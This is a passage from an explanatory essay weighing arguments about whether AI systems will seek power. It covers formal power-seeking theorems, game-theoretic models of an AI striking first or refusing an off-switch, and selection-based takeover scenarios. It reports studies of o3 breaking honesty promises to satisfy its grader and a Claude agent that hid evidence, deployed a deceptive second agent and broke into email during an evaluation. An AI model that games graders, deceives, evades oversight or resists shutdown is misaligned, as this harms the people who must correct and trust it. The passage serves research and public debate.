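| A more capable robot cuts that risk to 0.5% | 0.99 | 0.995 |
| The same robot, with a penalty of 0.02 for harming someone | 0.99 | 0.975 |
| The same penalty, but a 10% chance of being switched off | 0.90 | 0.975 |

Zador is right that the risk of retaliation can make an attack a bad choice. But the robot in the third row attacks and the one in the second does not, although they have the same goal, because greater ability has made violence worthwhile. LeCun is right that a safeguard in the objective can prevent the attack, but the last row shows that a small penalty fails when the stakes rise. A penalty larger than the value of the coffee would always work here, but designers of a real system would need to give enough weight to every kind of serious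 harm it could cause, including kinds they had not thought of.

LeCun also argued that the robot has no reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee, and that designers can change its objective if it misbehaves, much as parents teach children and governments pass laws. He added that machines are physically vulnerable, and that a second machine built only to stop a rogue one should beat it, because specialised machines outperform general ones. Russell found the last proposal "frankly terrifying". Bengio took him to mean that the defensive machines would have weapons and might have bad objectives of their own.

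The first of these replies works only if the task ends. A robot that must supply an office with coffee for years has a lasting reason to avoid being switched off. LeCun also said that essentially no AI system at the time was autonomous, but this is no longer a good answer because companies build agents out of language models.

LeCun and Russell drew opposite lessons from Facebook. LeCun said the company had stopped choosing posts to maximise clicks, and later stopped using time spent on the site as a criterion. He saw this as normal correction of a mistake. Russell replied that Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people, which LeCun had said only a very stupid designer would do. Both points are fair, since people do give powerful systems bad objectives and have usually been able to change them so far.

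Bengio thought the main disagreement was over whether people can fix such mismatches between a machine's goals and their own. He suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell would not accept even that much risk to humanity. He added that more powerful systems make each mistake more harmful and leave less time to correct it.

LeCun challenged instrumental convergence most directly by arguing that instrumental goals are much weaker drives than built-in ones. If they weren't, he asked, why don't orangutans try to dominate? But orangutans may lack the opportunity, so their restraint doesn't show how an agent would behave if control were useful and easy to get.

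### Power that costs little to take

Carlsmith thinks that some versions of the evolutionary objection do not address the actual argument for worrying about AI. That argument is based on the usefulness of power, which would give a machine with bad goals a reason to seek it. It does not depend on the fact that people seek power, so the evolutionary history of human ambition is not enough to answer it.

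Carlsmith takes another version of the objection more seriously. Natural selection often favoured ancestors who sought power, whereas AI developers can train systems not to seek it, and that might be fairly easy. A system could also have a bad goal that doesn't lead it to seek power. He imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid and, during certain storms, wrongly sends electricity to only one of two towns. Such a system could do a lot of harm without trying to stop its operators from correcting it.

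Carlsmith's doubt is about systems that understand the world well and plan ahead. To be safe despite its bad goals, such a system would have to repeatedly overlook that more power would help it achieve them. Most people similarly hardly ever consider murder as a way to solve a problem, but they also think it is wrong, and it seldom serves their other aims. Carlsmith expects people to consider it much more often when it does serve their aims, as it might for a sociopath in a lawless place.

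Another objection is that most people can plan but are not very power-hungry. Carlsmith answers that power is usually too hard for them to get to be worth pursuing. Few people devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. His argument resembles the imbalance-of-power hypothesis about chimpanzees, in which behaviour depends heavily on how easy and safe it is to take an opportunity. A highly capable AI system might be able to gain many kinds of power with little effort or risk.

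Carlsmith is not certain about any of this. He warns that abstract reasoning about instrumental convergence might mislead, since a system could plan in some loose sense without reliably noticing and using every route to power. In 2021 he estimated about a 5% chance that AI systems would permanently disempower humanity by 2070, with catastrophic results. A year later he raised the estimate to more than 10%.

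### From useful power to catastrophe

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that warnings about AI often run together three claims:

- Power would help agents to achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power.
- They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

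Thorstad accepts the first claim, but the others need separate arguments. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI system might likewise value power but care too much about people to take it from them.

The bank is a better test than Carlsmith's cheque, because picking up a cheque hurts nobody. Together the examples suggest that most people will take power when doing so is easy and harmless, but many will refuse if it means hurting others. Whether an AI system would refuse depends on how much weight it gives to the people it would hurt. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly note that a state can seek power without destroying all its competitors, perhaps because it gives at least a little weight to the welfare of foreigners.

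Thorstad thinks that current language models give some grounds for optimism on this point. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up research. This shows that the model could recognise an obvious but unstated moral limit. It is weaker evidence of how the model would act, because it didn't have to give anything up to answer well about an imaginary case.

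#### Counting possible goals

Some researchers have tried to prove that power-seeking is the usual result of pursuing a goal well. The best-known attempt is by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They define an agent's power in a situation as its average ability to achieve whatever goal it might turn out to have:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

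R(s) is the reward for being in situation s, and V(s) is the greatest total reward the agent can get from there. E is an average over the goals the agent might have. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, as δ does in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the agent's current situation, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

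Turner and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, actions that keep more options open are best for most goals. As a simplified example, suppose an agent can shut down or settle in any of five other states, and cares only about reaching its favourite of the six. If each is equally likely to be the favourite, shutting down is best in one case out of six, and in the other five the agent has a reason to stay switched on. Turner and colleagues stress that this result comes from the structure of the choices and doesn't depend on imagining that machines are like people.

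Thorstad objects that the count depends on how one describes the world. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of states that the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland contains 95 states and there are five others, then by the same reasoning the agent's favourite state would be in Dreamland 95% of the time. That would give us a very easy way to make AI safe. If this seems absurd, because a sensible agent would see little difference between one way of counting sheep and another, then counting states is not a good guide to what agents would do.

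Thorstad also objects to treating all arrangements of values as equally likely. There are many more ways to harm an old woman at a crossing than to help her across, but it isn't luck that most people would rather help. Neither upbringing nor training produces values at random. Finally, avoiding shutdown is not the same as disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues conjecture that their results extend to taking resources from others, but Thorstad finds little argument for that step.

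These are good objections to using the theorem as a forecast, but it is still useful as a description of what happens if nothing about training favours safe goals. Turner and colleagues expected later work to extend the theory from ideal agents to trained ones, and they made no claim about when large-scale power-seeking might become plausible.

#### Which kind of power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of the thesis. He assumes that an agent always chooses the option with the highest expected value by its own standards, and that we know nothing about its final goals. Most such agents will favour a position that lets them do everything another position does and more. But many real choices are between different kinds of power, and an agent's preference between those depends on what it wants.

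For example, suppose an agent must choose between two options, and there are four possible outcomes. The first option lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to one half, leaving the others at one sixth each. An easily pleased agent values three of the outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0, while a hard-to-please agent values one at 1 and the other three at 0.

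| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easily pleased | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An easily pleased agent prefers the power to prevent a disaster, while a hard-to-please agent prefers the power to pursue its favourite result. Neither option gives more power in general, so predicting an agent's choice requires knowing something about its goals.

Tarsney finds that an agent's behavior is easier to predict when it has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every agent of the kind he describes would be tempted to seize such power, unless it already expected to do very well or seizing power had very large downsides. The thesis would be much less useful for prediction in a world with many strong rivals, where seeking power is risky and means giving up a quiet life.

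He adds that one agent's power, in his sense, doesn't have to reduce another's. If several friends would each accept whatever pizza another suggested, each of them has complete power over what they order. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not give way.

Other philosophers question further steps in the argument. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that even agents with random desires would tend to favour choices that leave less to chance and preserve their desires. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds a tendency to keep options open but doubts that this would lead an agent to disempower humanity, since having fewer people to interact with could leave the agent with fewer options. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute that rational agents must preserve their goals. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism,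 Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that the thesis needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

Most of these critics do not rule out the danger. They show that power-seeking does not follow from intelligence and a randomly chosen goal alone, so a convincing forecast must also account for how people train AI systems and what opportunities the systems will have. Tarsney himself notes that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough reason to worry.

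### Agents with many values

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the systems theorist Francis Heylighen (2026) agrees with Pinker and LeCun that the desire to dominate comes from natural selection, which made organisms compete for resources. But he rejects the premise, shared by both sides, that a language model's intelligence is separate from its values. A language model learns from human writing, which mixes facts with judgements about what is sensible, relevant and decent. He argues that a model designing a paperclip factory would therefore never suggest human flesh as a raw material.

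Heylighen also argues that no agent could be both very intelligent and devoted to one rigid goal. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a chess game can unfold in about 4 × 10⁸⁸ ways. The real world offers far more possibilities than that, too many for any computer to check. Animals and people cope because they have many partly conflicting values that direct their attention to what matters. Fear restrains hunger, for instance, and concern for others restrains greed. Heylighen thinks that a flexible AI system would need a similar mixture, which would stop it from following one goal to an extreme.

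This is a good reason to doubt that a future AI system would resemble the single-minded paperclip maker. But the chess example also counts against his argument. Chess programs play extremely well with the single goal of winning because they learn or are given shortcuts for judging which moves deserve attention. An agent seeking power could likewise deal with the few obstacles most likely to stop it, without examining every possible one.

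An agent with many values can still seek domination. Chimpanzees have friends, fears and appetites, and still raid their neighbours, and many conquerors loved their children. Restraint depends on the agent caring enough about the people in its way, and continuing to care when it has a lot to gain.

Heylighen's argument is also in tension with the argument from evolution. If language models absorb human values from human writing, they may pick up some traits that evolved in humans, without having evolved. Heylighen expects them to learn mainly decent values, because most published writing condemns crime and cruelty. But people also write admiringly about conquerors, and he himself describes history as full of wars and coups.

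He accepts that an AI system might take unethical steps towards a harmless goal. For example, it might try to save a user's job by looking for material to blackmail the user's boss. He trusts training and other safeguards to prevent this. His position is therefore close to LeCun's, and it raises the same question about how reliable the safeguards would be.

### When a capable agent would prefer a bargain

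Even an agent that wants what people have might do better to bargain for it than to fight. Political scientists study this choice with the bargaining model of war. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, by the philosopher Goldstein, applies the model to AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can anticipate what others will do, and have roughly human-level power.

Suppose two sides want the same prize, worth 100. The stronger side has a 70% chance of winning a war, and a war would do 10 worth of damage to each side.

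- The stronger side can expect 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 from fighting.
- The weaker side can expect 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20.
- Any deal that gives the stronger side between 60 and 80 is therefore better for both than war.

The range is 20 wide because war would destroy 20 in total, and a deal lets the two sides share what they save. A clever and entirely selfish agent would prefer such a deal to war. This is the best argument for expecting intelligence to reduce fighting even among agents that care nothing for each other.

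A bargained peace has the same limits as cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, since it depends on each side being able to hurt the other. If the stronger side had a 99% chance of winning resources worth 100, and war cost each side 1, it would accept no less than 98. For this reason, Goldstein leaves out AI systems far more powerful than people, comparing their position to that of a person stepping on an anthill. Even a deal that avoids war can leave people dominated, for example if they keep only 2% of the world's resources because they cannot resist.

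#### Deals that a change in power can break

Peace is harder to keep when one side is getting stronger. Suppose two sides are dividing something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. Both know that the stronger side's chance of winning will soon rise from 70% to 95%. The stronger side could then expect 95 − 10 = 85 from a war, so it would accept no less than 85 and leave the weaker side at most 15. The weaker side can expect 30 − 10 = 20 from fighting now, so it may attack first, even though both sides would be better off if the stronger one could commit to today's terms. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Goldstein cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which aimed to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons.

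The stronger side might avoid war by paying in advance. Suppose the prize of 100 is available every year, the balance of power shifts after the first year, and one war would settle who gets it in every year.

| | Weaker side's expected gain from fighting now | Most it could get from peace |
|---|---|---|
| One year after the shift | 0.3 × 200 − 10 = 50 | 100 + 15 = 115 |
| Four years after the shift | 0.3 × 500 − 10 = 140 | 100 + 30 = 130 |

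If only one year follows the first, the stronger side can easily make peace worthwhile by giving up more of the first year's prize. If four years follow, giving up all of that prize is not enough, because the stronger side would later insist on at least 0.95 × 400 − 10 = 370 of the remaining 400. A large, lasting shift is therefore more dangerous than a small one. Goldstein also cites work by the political scientist James Fearon suggesting that gradual shifts are easier to manage by bargaining than sudden ones.

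Goldstein expects AI to cause large and sudden shifts in power, because systems improve as developers use more data and computing power, sometimes gain new abilities abruptly, and increasingly help to build their successors. In his model, people would be the side losing power, so they would have the reason to strike first. An AI system that foresaw this might attack before they did, even if it had no wish to dominate them. Its reasons would include an expectation of being attacked, but not the emotional fear that drives reactive aggression.

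Some of the most important disputes between people and AI systems would be about power. An AI system would weaken its position in every later negotiation by agreeing to an off-switch, as people would by agreeing to let it improve itself. A compromise would not solve the problem, because even limited self-improvement would give the system more bargaining power next time.

#### Misjudging the odds

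War can also break out because both sides are too optimistic. In the original example, suppose the stronger side still puts its chance of winning at 70%, but the weaker side puts its own chance at 60%. The stronger side will demand at least 60 and the weaker side at least 50, which add up to more than the prize. With the costs of war in that example, a deal is possible only if the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to no more than 120%.

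Goldstein gives several reasons to expect such mistakes. Scores on AI tests do not measure a system's chances of winning a conflict, developers do not fully understand how their systems work, and nobody has experience of war between people and machines. Each side might also bluff. People might assume that machines will always obey, and so see no need to bargain with them.

#### Limits that both sides recognise

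Once a war has begun, both sides may still want to limit it. Goldstein represents this as a stag hunt:

| | Other side limits the war | Other side fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the war | 0.4 | 0 |
| Fight a total war | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Each figure is the payoff to the side making the choice. If q is the chance that the other side will show restraint, restraint is worth 0.4q on average and total war is worth 0.3q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.2q. Restraint is therefore better only when q is above 50%, so each side needs some reason to expect restraint from the other.

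In human wars, borders, coastlines and the distinction between soldiers and civilians help each side expect the other to limit its attacks, because both have similar things to lose. An AI system might have no cities or civilians, and its data centres might be inside human cities. Neither side could then easily retaliate in kind or signal where it intended to stop.

To make peace more likely, Goldstein suggests measuring AI abilities better, limiting how quickly they grow, and giving AI systems a stake in peace through trade, property rights or a role in democratic government. He also considers giving them their own territory, such as Antarctica. Property and political rights would make peace more valuable to an AI system, but would also give it resources it could use to demand more later.

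## Whether AI development resembles domestication or natural selection

AI development involves a form of selection. Developers make many versions of a system, discard most of them and build on the ones that do best, and customers then choose between rival companies' products. Pinker and LeCun find it reassuring that AI systems have no evolutionary history. But if selection gave chimpanzees their readiness to attack lone strangers and dogs their tolerance of people, AI systems' behavior may depend on what developers and customers select for.

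### Hendrycks's argument from competition

The biologist Richard Lewontin wrote in 1970 that natural selection occurs whenever individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents. These conditions don't require genes or living things. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI development meets all three, because there are many AI systems, some are more successful than others, and developers copy the successful ones. He adds that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, so the most influential AI agents will probably pursue their own interests with little regard for people.

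Hendrycks illustrates this with an invented story. Companies give AI agents goals such as planning a marketing campaign, along with limits such as "don't break the law". A less responsible company tells its agent only not to get caught. That agent can do everything a law-abiding agent can, plus a few profitable things that the other can't, so it tends to do better, and rival companies copy it or lose business. Agents that have worked well for months get less supervision and more power, including access to bank accounts and the authority to hire and fire. Agents that gain influence and persuade people not to switch them off last longest, even though nobody set out to build such agents.

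Whether and how fast this would happen depends on how well people police it. Suppose that 1% of agents follow the looser rule, that it raises their profits by 3%, and that companies copy agents in proportion to their profits. The looser agents become the majority after 156 generations. That many human generations would take thousands of years, but Hendrycks thinks several AI generations could fit into a few minutes. If people catch and withdraw 5% of the looser agents in each generation, the ratio of looser agents to others is multiplied by 1.03 × 0.95, or about 0.98, each generation, and the looser agents slowly die out.

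Hendrycks does not think the outcome is inevitable. He proposes designing agents' motivations carefully, limiting what they can do and building institutions that encourage cooperation. But he doubts that a few conscientious developers would be enough, because less altruistic agents from other developers could outcompete theirs.

### Boudry and Friederich's comparison with domestic animals

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding meets them too. Dogs vary, pups take after their parents, and some dogs have more pups than others. Yet breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs, partly by killing aggressive ones or keeping them from breeding. So competition to reproduce doesn't always make animals selfish, because the result depends on who or what determines which animals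 reproduce.

To describe the difference, Boudry and Friederich borrow a framework from the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. These include how accurately individuals copy themselves, whether they have specialised reproductive cells, whether small changes in design bring small changes in success, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than on luck. An empire that grows at its neighbours' expense but has no clear offspring is a marginal case. Boudry and Friederich think that AI development is also far from typical:

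| Dimension | Typical natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Random mutation, often with sexual reproduction | Unclear: perhaps copying errors, perhaps designers' deliberate changes |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | Also from rival companies and openly shared systems |
| Choice of which variants spread | Nobody makes it | People make it, with some idea of the results |

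Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. Many regard house cats as only partly domesticated because most of them choose their own mates. AI systems are domesticated by this test, because companies decide which versions to develop, release and retire. Foresight matters most to Boudry and Friederich's argument. They expect developers to weed out systems that show signs of selfishness, deceit or a desire for dominance.

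Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of shifting between two meanings of natural selection. He uses Lewontin's broad definition, which covers dog breeding, to show that selection will act on AI. But his conclusion that the survivors will be selfish relies on what happens under blind selection, where nobody is choosing. Hendrycks sets aside the distinction between deliberate and blind selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the distinction doesn't affect whether selection occurs, but think it is decisive for which traits selection produces.

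Dog breeding seems a fair counterexample to the claim that competition always produces selfishness. It is much weaker evidence that AI will be safe, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge. People have also bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for lethality. Those systems would still be domesticated, because people would control their reproduction.

### Whether competition rewards safety

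Much of the dispute is about emphasis. Both papers accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, and that AI systems left to copy themselves and compete for resources would be very dangerous. Their factual disagreement is about whether the people who build, buy and regulate AI will keep choosing against the traits Hendrycks fears when those traits are profitable.

Boudry and Friederich look to older technologies for evidence. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines that seem dangerous. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has become one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy produced, although critics predicted that competition would erode its safety standards.

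These examples work best for faults that hurt customers and are hard to hide, such as those that cause plane crashes. But a company may be happy with an AI agent that quietly cheats a third party. Boudry and Friederich mention two other differences. AI has so many uses that regulators will struggle to list everything that could go wrong, and engineers understand little of what happens inside it. On the second, they reply that breeders managed for centuries without knowing about DNA, and that selecting an animal without understanding it is still not blind selection. But they also mention that potato breeders have sometimes produced poisonous plants, so deliberate selection can still have unwanted results.

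Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, deliberately recreated this kind of accident. They set up populations of 20 agents that all ran on the same version of Anthropic's language model Claude and differed only in their written instructions. For 25 rounds, the agents solved arithmetic problems involving five-digit multiplication. When an agent went bankrupt, it was replaced by a new one with a reworded copy of a successful agent's instructions.

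Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In a second, wrong answers cost nothing, but the agent paid 1 unit for each token (a word or part of a word) it wrote. An agent that wrote 309 tokens a round, the average at the start, would lose 209 units a round and go bankrupt in the fifth. In a third, neutral version, the researchers removed two agents at random each round.

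| | Accuracy, first round to last | Tokens per answer, first round to last |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Random removal | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The second market favoured brief agents. Because working through a problem takes tokens, it also favoured inaccurate ones, although it did not pay them to be wrong. Breeding foxes for tameness may have changed their coats as a similar side effect. The agents could not have planned their inaccuracy, because they did not know the payment rules, got no feedback and had no memory.

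The experiment partly supports both sides. Hendrycks is right that a market can spread a trait nobody wants, even when no one has bad intentions. But the market with fines for wrong answers ended up with accurate agents, as Boudry and Friederich would expect. Pilgrim and colleagues also chose two traits that they knew went together, and customers would soon abandon an arithmetic service that was wrong nine times out of ten. Deceit is a harder case because customers may never discover it.

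Developers may also release systems that worry them. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined its foundation's board, described developers who continue because "if I don't do this, someone else will". Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports that Christiano fears a "race to the bottom". This is close to Hendrycks's view of competition. People would still choose which systems to build, but they would be less free to choose the safe ones.

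### What training rewards

Training selects among behaviours within each AI system before a market can choose between finished systems. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a grader scores them, and the training process adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader, which may be a person, another model or an automatic test, corresponds to the breeder in domestication.

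Heylighen sides with Boudry and Friederich here. He sees nothing in the way people train and select AI that would create a desire for control. People select AI systems for being useful, and he thinks this makes them submissive or even sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. He warns instead that chatbots encourage people's delusions, and he cites cases of psychosis and suicide. A sycophantic system can please people without doing them any good, even if it doesn't try to dominate them.

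Christiano finds that gap much more alarming. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Christiano and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton warned that this method rewards a model for getting a high score and does not teach it to genuinely help people. As models become more capable, they learn to game the grading. Hinton added that a system whose answers people like may not be pursuing the goals those people intended.

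Christiano thinks this could end in an AI takeover, in which AI systems with their own goals would control what happens on Earth and people could not stop them. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano put the chance at "something like a coin flip" within three years if development continues as fast as possible. A few days later, he told Patel (2026) in the interview *Paul Christiano* that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. Patel summarizes him as believing that better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. These are one expert's judgements rather than results from a model or experiment, though few people know the training methods better.

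#### Testing whether a model follows its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested the first step in Christiano's argument, that training can make a model care about its grader. This is hard to measure because a model that aims to help and one that aims for a high score behave identically whenever the grader rewards real help. The researchers separated the two by changing what the model believed.

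Researchers copied a version of o3, an older OpenAI reasoning model, from partway through its training. They trained one copy further on invented documents implying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another copy on documents implying the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

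| Stage of o3's training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Late in training, the model's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted. A second test used trivial preferences about coding style, such as which quotation marks to use. As training went on, the model increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users and developers. Its choices between other authorities changed comparatively little, so it was not just becoming more obedient in general. Højmark and colleagues also tested a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. Its choices shifted towards the grader's preferences by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

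These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so their promise-breaking rates are not those of a finished product. The invented documents also made both copies of the earlier model more honest, perhaps because they mentioned honesty so often. Still, the difference between the two stages supports Christiano's claim that training for high scores can teach a model to pursue the score.

This is also a problem for Boudry and Friederich's confidence in foresight. The developers chose which models to keep, but they had to judge them by their behaviour, and a model that aims for a high score may behave just like one that aims to help. Punishing a score-seeking model's mistakes may teach it only what earns a reward in that setting.

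A forum post, *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, offers a more hopeful account of what training strengthens. It suggests that a model might see training as a way to become better at serving people. If that purpose shapes its answers and the answers score well, training would strengthen the motive along with the skill. The post also raises the question of whether such a model would score lower than one that cheats. Good motives might survive a great deal of training if graders rarely reward cheating, but training could select against them if graders often do.

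### Good manners and strategic behaviour

Even successful domestication might not reduce proactive aggression, the more dangerous kind. Belyaev's gloved-hand test selected foxes with little fear or reactive aggression, and on Wrangham's account human self-domestication left proactive aggression high. Boudry and Friederich list docility, obedience and non-aggression together as traits that breeders might want, without separating the two kinds of aggression. A chatbot's politeness to a user who insults it shows something like low reactive aggression, but not what the chatbot would do if it could gain a lot by deceiving that user.

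Suppose that one AI system in ten would exploit people if it safely could, and that exploitative and non-exploitative systems are both polite in 99% of conversations because rudeness gains them nothing. After a polite conversation, the chance that the system is exploitative is still one in ten. Politeness would be informative only if exploitative systems were also bad-tempered. If they were polite only half the time, one polite conversation would lower the chance to about 5%. Reactive and proactive aggression often occur together in violent teenagers, which gives some reason to expect that link in AI systems. But AI systems, unlike teenagers, go through training that rewards politeness, so the link may not hold for them.

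Christiano gave an example of an AI system that plotted without any sign of temper. According to Field, the UK AI Security Institute gave a Claude agent a challenge during a safety evaluation, and the agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the software's maintainers got in its way, it hid the evidence and created a second agent that posed as a user and argued that the request was reasonable. It also broke into a maintainer's email. This behaviour is much closer to proactive aggression than to an outburst, and the second agent served as a kind of ally. However, the agent was pursuing a task people had given it, and one incident can't show how common such behaviour is.

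An AI system may detect that it is being tested, whereas a fox does not know what the gloved hand is for. Gibbs reports Christiano's warning that models already adjust their behaviour to what an evaluator appears to want. Boudry and Friederich consider a selfish system that hides its selfishness so that people will keep it. They object that this argument is close to circular, because a system would already need to be selfish to have a motive for hiding it. They add that natural selection could produce such selfishness only if each generation became slightly more selfish without developers noticing and acting against it.

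The o3 results weaken the objection about circularity. A model can start telling its grader what the grader wants to hear without caring about its own survival, because ordinary training can reward that behavior. But a model that pursues high scores may not pursue power over people. Højmark and colleagues suggest two ways in which it might become more dangerous. It could try to seize control of the scoring itself, or it could be pursuing approval only to protect some other goal and have no reason to behave well once its graders no longer had power over it. Their experiment did not test for either.

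The politeness of current systems is some evidence that they have decent values, and so is the judgment of a researcher at Anthropic. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub (2025), judged most language models of the time to be "pretty well aligned". He thought he would probably trust the considered values of one of them, Claude 3 Opus, over those of a typical person, but he was still very worried about future systems.

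### If people stop controlling which systems spread

Domestic animals that escape and breed on their own become feral. Boudry and Friederich think AI systems could do the same if they began copying themselves without supervision, as computer viruses do. If the copies also varied and competed for money and computing time, blind selection could favour those that resisted being switched off. They agree with Hendrycks on this point, and conclude that people must keep control over which systems get copied.

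People could also give up that control gradually, even if no AI system escapes. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) notes that AI systems already play a substantial and growing part in designing their successors, so the traits of future systems will depend partly on how well earlier ones design and spread their descendants. Boudry and Friederich reply that highly intelligent systems would plan their own development rather than leave it to blind selection. That seems plausible, but it is less reassuring than their argument about breeders, because dogs are gentle as a result of breeders wanting gentle dogs, and an AI system would choose its successors according to its own goals.

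If humans have only partial control over AI systems, each might depend on the other to prosper. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models this situation by making the reproduction of AI systems depend partly on what people give back to them. In this model, selection can favour a mixture of behaviour that benefits people and behaviour that serves the AI system itself.

A simplified example shows how a lineage that produces both helpful and self-serving systems can outgrow one that produces only one kind. Suppose that good and bad years alternate. In good years, people reward helpful systems, whose numbers double, while self-serving ones fall to 40% of their previous number. In bad years, people have nothing to give, and the figures reverse. Over two years, a purely helpful or purely self-serving lineage shrinks by a fifth (2 × 0.4 = 0.8). A lineage that produces half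 of each kind every year grows by a factor of (2 + 0.4) ÷ 2 = 1.2 each year, or 1.44 over the two years. In such a world, a mostly helpful lineage would keep producing some self-serving systems.

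## Language models in cooperation games and simulated wars

Researchers can put a trained model in a situation where it could gain at someone else's expense and count how often it does so. They have done this with economic games like those in earlier studies of people, and with invented wars and companies. The games below all used models released before the second half of 2026, so the scores come from older systems than those in use at the end of that year.

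### Six economic games

A reasoning model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) tested whether these steps make a model more or less generous. They compared ordinary models with reasoning versions from the same company. Each model played each of six games 100 times. The researchers gave it the rules and told it that everything else, including the best strategy and any future interaction, was uncertain.

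Three of the games measured cooperation: the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game, and the dictator game, in which a player with 100 points decides how many to give to a partner who has none.

| Ordinary model → reasoning version | Cooperated in prisoner's dilemma | Contributed to public good | Share given away as dictator |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% | 50% → 42% |
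| Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% | 47% → 30% |
| DeepSeek: V3 → R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% | 49% → 28% |
| Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet → extended thinking | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% | 41% → 32% |

The reasoning version was less generous in every comparison, but by very different amounts. Google's model went from nearly always cooperating to almost never cooperating, while Anthropic's hardly changed in the first two games. DeepSeek's ordinary model defected 97% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, far more often than Anthropic's did with reasoning switched on. The company that trained a model seems to have mattered at least as much as whether the model reasoned.

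The other three games tested whether a model would give up points to punish unfairness. In one, it could give up 6 points to take 30 from a player who had robbed somebody else. GPT-4o did so in 98% of trials and o1 in 59%. Results were mixed for the other companies, and DeepSeek's and Anthropic's reasoning models punished the robber slightly more often than their ordinary models did.

Punishment was the only way to hurt another player in any of these games, so the games measure generosity much better than aggression. o1 stopped helping but did nothing openly offensive, as Li and Shirado point out.

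Li and Shirado also had groups of four play the public goods game for ten rounds, in every mix of GPT-4o and o1. All-GPT-4o groups cooperated almost all the time and earned an average of 3,932 points, while all-o1 groups cooperated about 20% of the time and earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on them, but the more o1 players a group had, the less the group as a whole earned. In groups with two of each, cooperation started at about 58% and settled below 50%.

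This is roughly the opposite of what Proto and colleagues found among students, whose high-scoring groups learned to cooperate. The students knew from the start that there was a 75% chance of another round, whereas the models were told only afterwards that they would play again. That could explain a selfish first move, but it does not explain ten selfish rounds well.

### Repeated games with punishment

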